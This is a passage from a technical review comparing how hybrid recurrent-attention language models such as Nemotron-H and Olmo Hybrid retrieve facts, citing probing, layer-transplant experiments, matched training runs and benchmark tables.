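In Nemotron-H, a linear probe could first read the key at layer 29. The tendency to answer "garden" peaked at the input to layer 40, the model's last attention layer, then fell sharply across that layer while the tendency to answer "office" rose. In all twelve models, the key lost influence and the finished answer gained it across a layer containing attention. Attention accounted for 95% of this conversion in Nemotron-H.

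The recurrent layers carry the key forward to that point. In all four hybrids tested, replacing these layers' outputs with those from a run where the key was Bob shifted part of the lookup to Bob. At layer 40, the changes in eight attention heads alone reproduced almost all of this effect, and holding every head in the layer fixed removed it.

Position also influences recall, but less than the key does. When Kale and colleagues arranged the facts so that the key and position pointed to different places, the key's place ranked first among seven candidates in 39% of cases in Nemotron-H, against 14% by chance. In a simpler test, where they only moved Alice to a new place, it ranked first in 86% of cases.

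Kale and colleagues also tested the recurrent layers after the last attention layer by replacing their stored memory with that from a prompt in which Alice and Bob had swapped places. In four of seven hybrids, this raised the odds of Alice's new place against her old one, by a factor of 2.7 in Nemotron-H. The recurrent layers can therefore do some lookup themselves.

The effect is too small to change the answer in normal use. For example, if attention gives "garden" a hypothetical lead of 4 logits, the odds are about 55 to 1, and a factor of 2.7 reduces them to about 20 to 1. The effect also nearly disappeared when the values were numbers instead of places. Architecture alone does not determine which models show the effect, since Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 does but the larger model that Nvidia pruned and distilled to make it does not.

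### Whether the three accounts agree

The removal, query-building and key-handoff studies all indicate that attention makes the main lookup. When the question names the key, recurrent layers pass it from the question to an attention layer. When the key has to be found first, the probe evidence suggests that an earlier attention layer finds it. Recurrent layers then carry it to a later attention layer.

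Researchers disagree about whether the recurrent layers contribute to retrieval, and the evidence from the transplant studies is stronger. Kale and colleagues found recurrent layers carrying the key in four hybrids, including RecurrentGemma-9B, which Michalak and Abreu also tested. However, RecurrentGemma-9B showed no lookup after its last attention layer, so attention may well do all the final reading in that model.

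The experiments that erase one memory are also compatible with this. Afendulev and colleagues erased the recurrent state of the context but not of the question, so the recurrent layers could still determine what attention retrieved. Their zero for the recurrent state means it does not store dictionary entries in a usable form, but the recurrent layers may still be needed to retrieve them.

### Seventeen models with one recipe

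Interventions on finished models can't show how the arrangement of layers affects recall, because each hybrid was trained on different data. *Understanding and Enhancing Mamba-Transformer Hybrids for Memory Recall and Language Modeling* (Lee, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained 17 models on the same 100 billion tokens with the same settings. The models included Mamba, attention limited to the last 2,000 tokens, and several combinations of the two. Most had about 430 million parameters.

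Hybrids of Mamba and attention did better than either component alone. Sequential hybrids recalled better from shorter texts, and parallel hybrids from longer ones. In sequential hybrids, the outputs of neighbouring Mamba and attention layers had high cosine similarity. In parallel hybrids they were much less similar, especially in early and middle layers. Lee and colleagues suggest that this separation preserves the strengths of each component and helps with long texts. They did not test whether changing the similarity affects recall, and an offset shared by the outputs could also raise their cosine similarity.

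Removing the first block lowered scores on recall tasks by up to 90%. Zeng and colleagues found a similar dependence on the first recurrent layer, and the first layer also accounted for most of the effect of random removals in Qwen3.5-0.8B. Removing this layer damages general prediction too, so it is probably essential for processing tokens and not a site of recall in particular.

### Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid

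The closest comparison at a larger scale comes from Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI. Merrill and colleagues trained Olmo Hybrid 7B on up to 6 trillion tokens, with the same data mixture as the transformer Olmo 3 7B and the same recipe apart from a few small changes to the training settings. They replaced three quarters of the layers with Gated DeltaNet. To keep the sizes close, they used 30 heads instead of 32, which gave the hybrid 7.0 billion parameters and left the transformer at 6.8 billion.

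Three quarters of Olmo 3's layers can see only the last 4,096 tokens, and these are the layers the hybrid model replaces. The remaining quarter use full attention in both models, so the comparison is between a fixed-size state and a limited window.

The hybrid reached the same loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens and the same MMLU score with 49% fewer. By these measures, changing the architecture was worth 1.5 to 2 times as much training text. The benchmark scores after each stage are more mixed:

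| Benchmark | Olmo 3, pretrained | Hybrid, pretrained | Olmo 3, after mid-training | Hybrid, after mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Code | 19.6 | 17.1 | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Multiple choice, science | 64.0 | 67.4 | 67.3 | 70.9 |
| Multiple choice, other | 71.9 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 81.3 |
| General questions | 68.5 | 66.8 | 71.3 | 73.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 31.2 | 35.7 | 36.6 | 43.1 |

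Mid-training, a later training stage on selected data, raised Olmo 3's mathematics score by 36.5 points, about ten times the 3.7-point gap between the two architectures before that stage. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the transformer gained 5.4 points from mid-training, close to the 4.5-point gap between the architectures. The relative importance of architecture and training therefore depends heavily on the test.

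The pretrained columns are the fairer comparison. For mid-training, Merrill and colleagues trained the hybrid on the data used for the larger Olmo 3 32B, doubled the batch size and merged two separate runs, so some of its later lead may come from those changes.

RULER, a benchmark of finding and combining information in long texts, shows how the two models differ with length:

| Model and method for extending its context | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
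|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, YaRN | 95.8 | 89.3 | 83.2 | 78.9 | 70.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, YaRN | 92.8 | 91.3 | 90.0 | 84.7 | 76.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, DroPE | 92.2 | 89.8 | 88.4 | 86.2 | 85.0 |

Merrill and colleagues report that a hybrid model gains 14.1 points over a transformer at 64,000 tokens, but the two models were extended by different methods, YaRN, which adjusts the position embeddings, and DroPE, which removes them. When both use YaRN, the gain is 6.0 points. The transformer is ahead by 3.0 points at 4,000 tokens, where the attention windows of its limited layers still cover almost all the text, and falls behind once the text outgrows those windows. A transformer with full attention in every layer might not fall behind.

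Merrill and colleagues also prove, under standard assumptions, that a hybrid can solve a problem that neither attention nor Gated DeltaNet can express alone. For example, a program might store the list [0, 1, 0, 1], set a = 3 and c = 2, swap a and c, and then ask for the list entry at position a, counting from zero. The model has to track the swap to learn that a is now 2, then retrieve the entry at that position, which is 0. A recurrent layer can track the swap and attention can retrieve the entry, much as Zeng and colleagues found in trained models.

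### Where the difference in loss comes from

Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, compared the loss of the two Olmo models on every token of the same texts. The hybrid had lower loss on most kinds of token. The difference was 0.038 nats on content words such as nouns and verbs (a probability about 4% higher for the right word) and 0.024 on function words such as "the" and "of". The advantage nearly disappeared when the token completed a long sequence that had already appeared, and it was smaller for closing brackets than for opening ones.

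Controlled prompts showed the same pattern. The hybrid was better at remembering which of two people had a given role or attribute, and the transformer was better at choosing the right closing bracket. Li and Merrill suggest that recurrent layers help a model keep track of the state of a document, while attention handles copying and matching. The small size of some word classes explains little of the pattern. Li and Merrill note that a small class leaves little room for any model to improve, since knowing the class already narrows the choice, but their upper limit on the improvement is the logarithm of the number of words in the class. Even for eight words, that is 2.1 nats, nearly 90 times the gap they measured on function words.

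The Olmo Hybrid project includes three smaller models with 1 billion parameters each and matched data and training budgets: a transformer, a hybrid and a pure recurrent model (Gated DeltaNet). Across all tokens, the transformer and the pure recurrent model performed about equally well. On content words that did not repeat an earlier sequence, the hybrid was best and the transformer worst. On tokens that completed a repeated five-token sequence, the pure recurrent model's loss was 0.10 to 0.20 nats higher than that of the other two, so it gave the right token a probability about 10 to 18% lower.

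This comparison is better controlled than those of Mamba with Pythia, because one group trained all three models to be compared. The recurrent model still copied less well, though more training on copying might narrow the gap. The gap persisted across the checkpoints that Li and Merrill scored throughout training, but each architecture was trained only once, and none was fine-tuned on recall.
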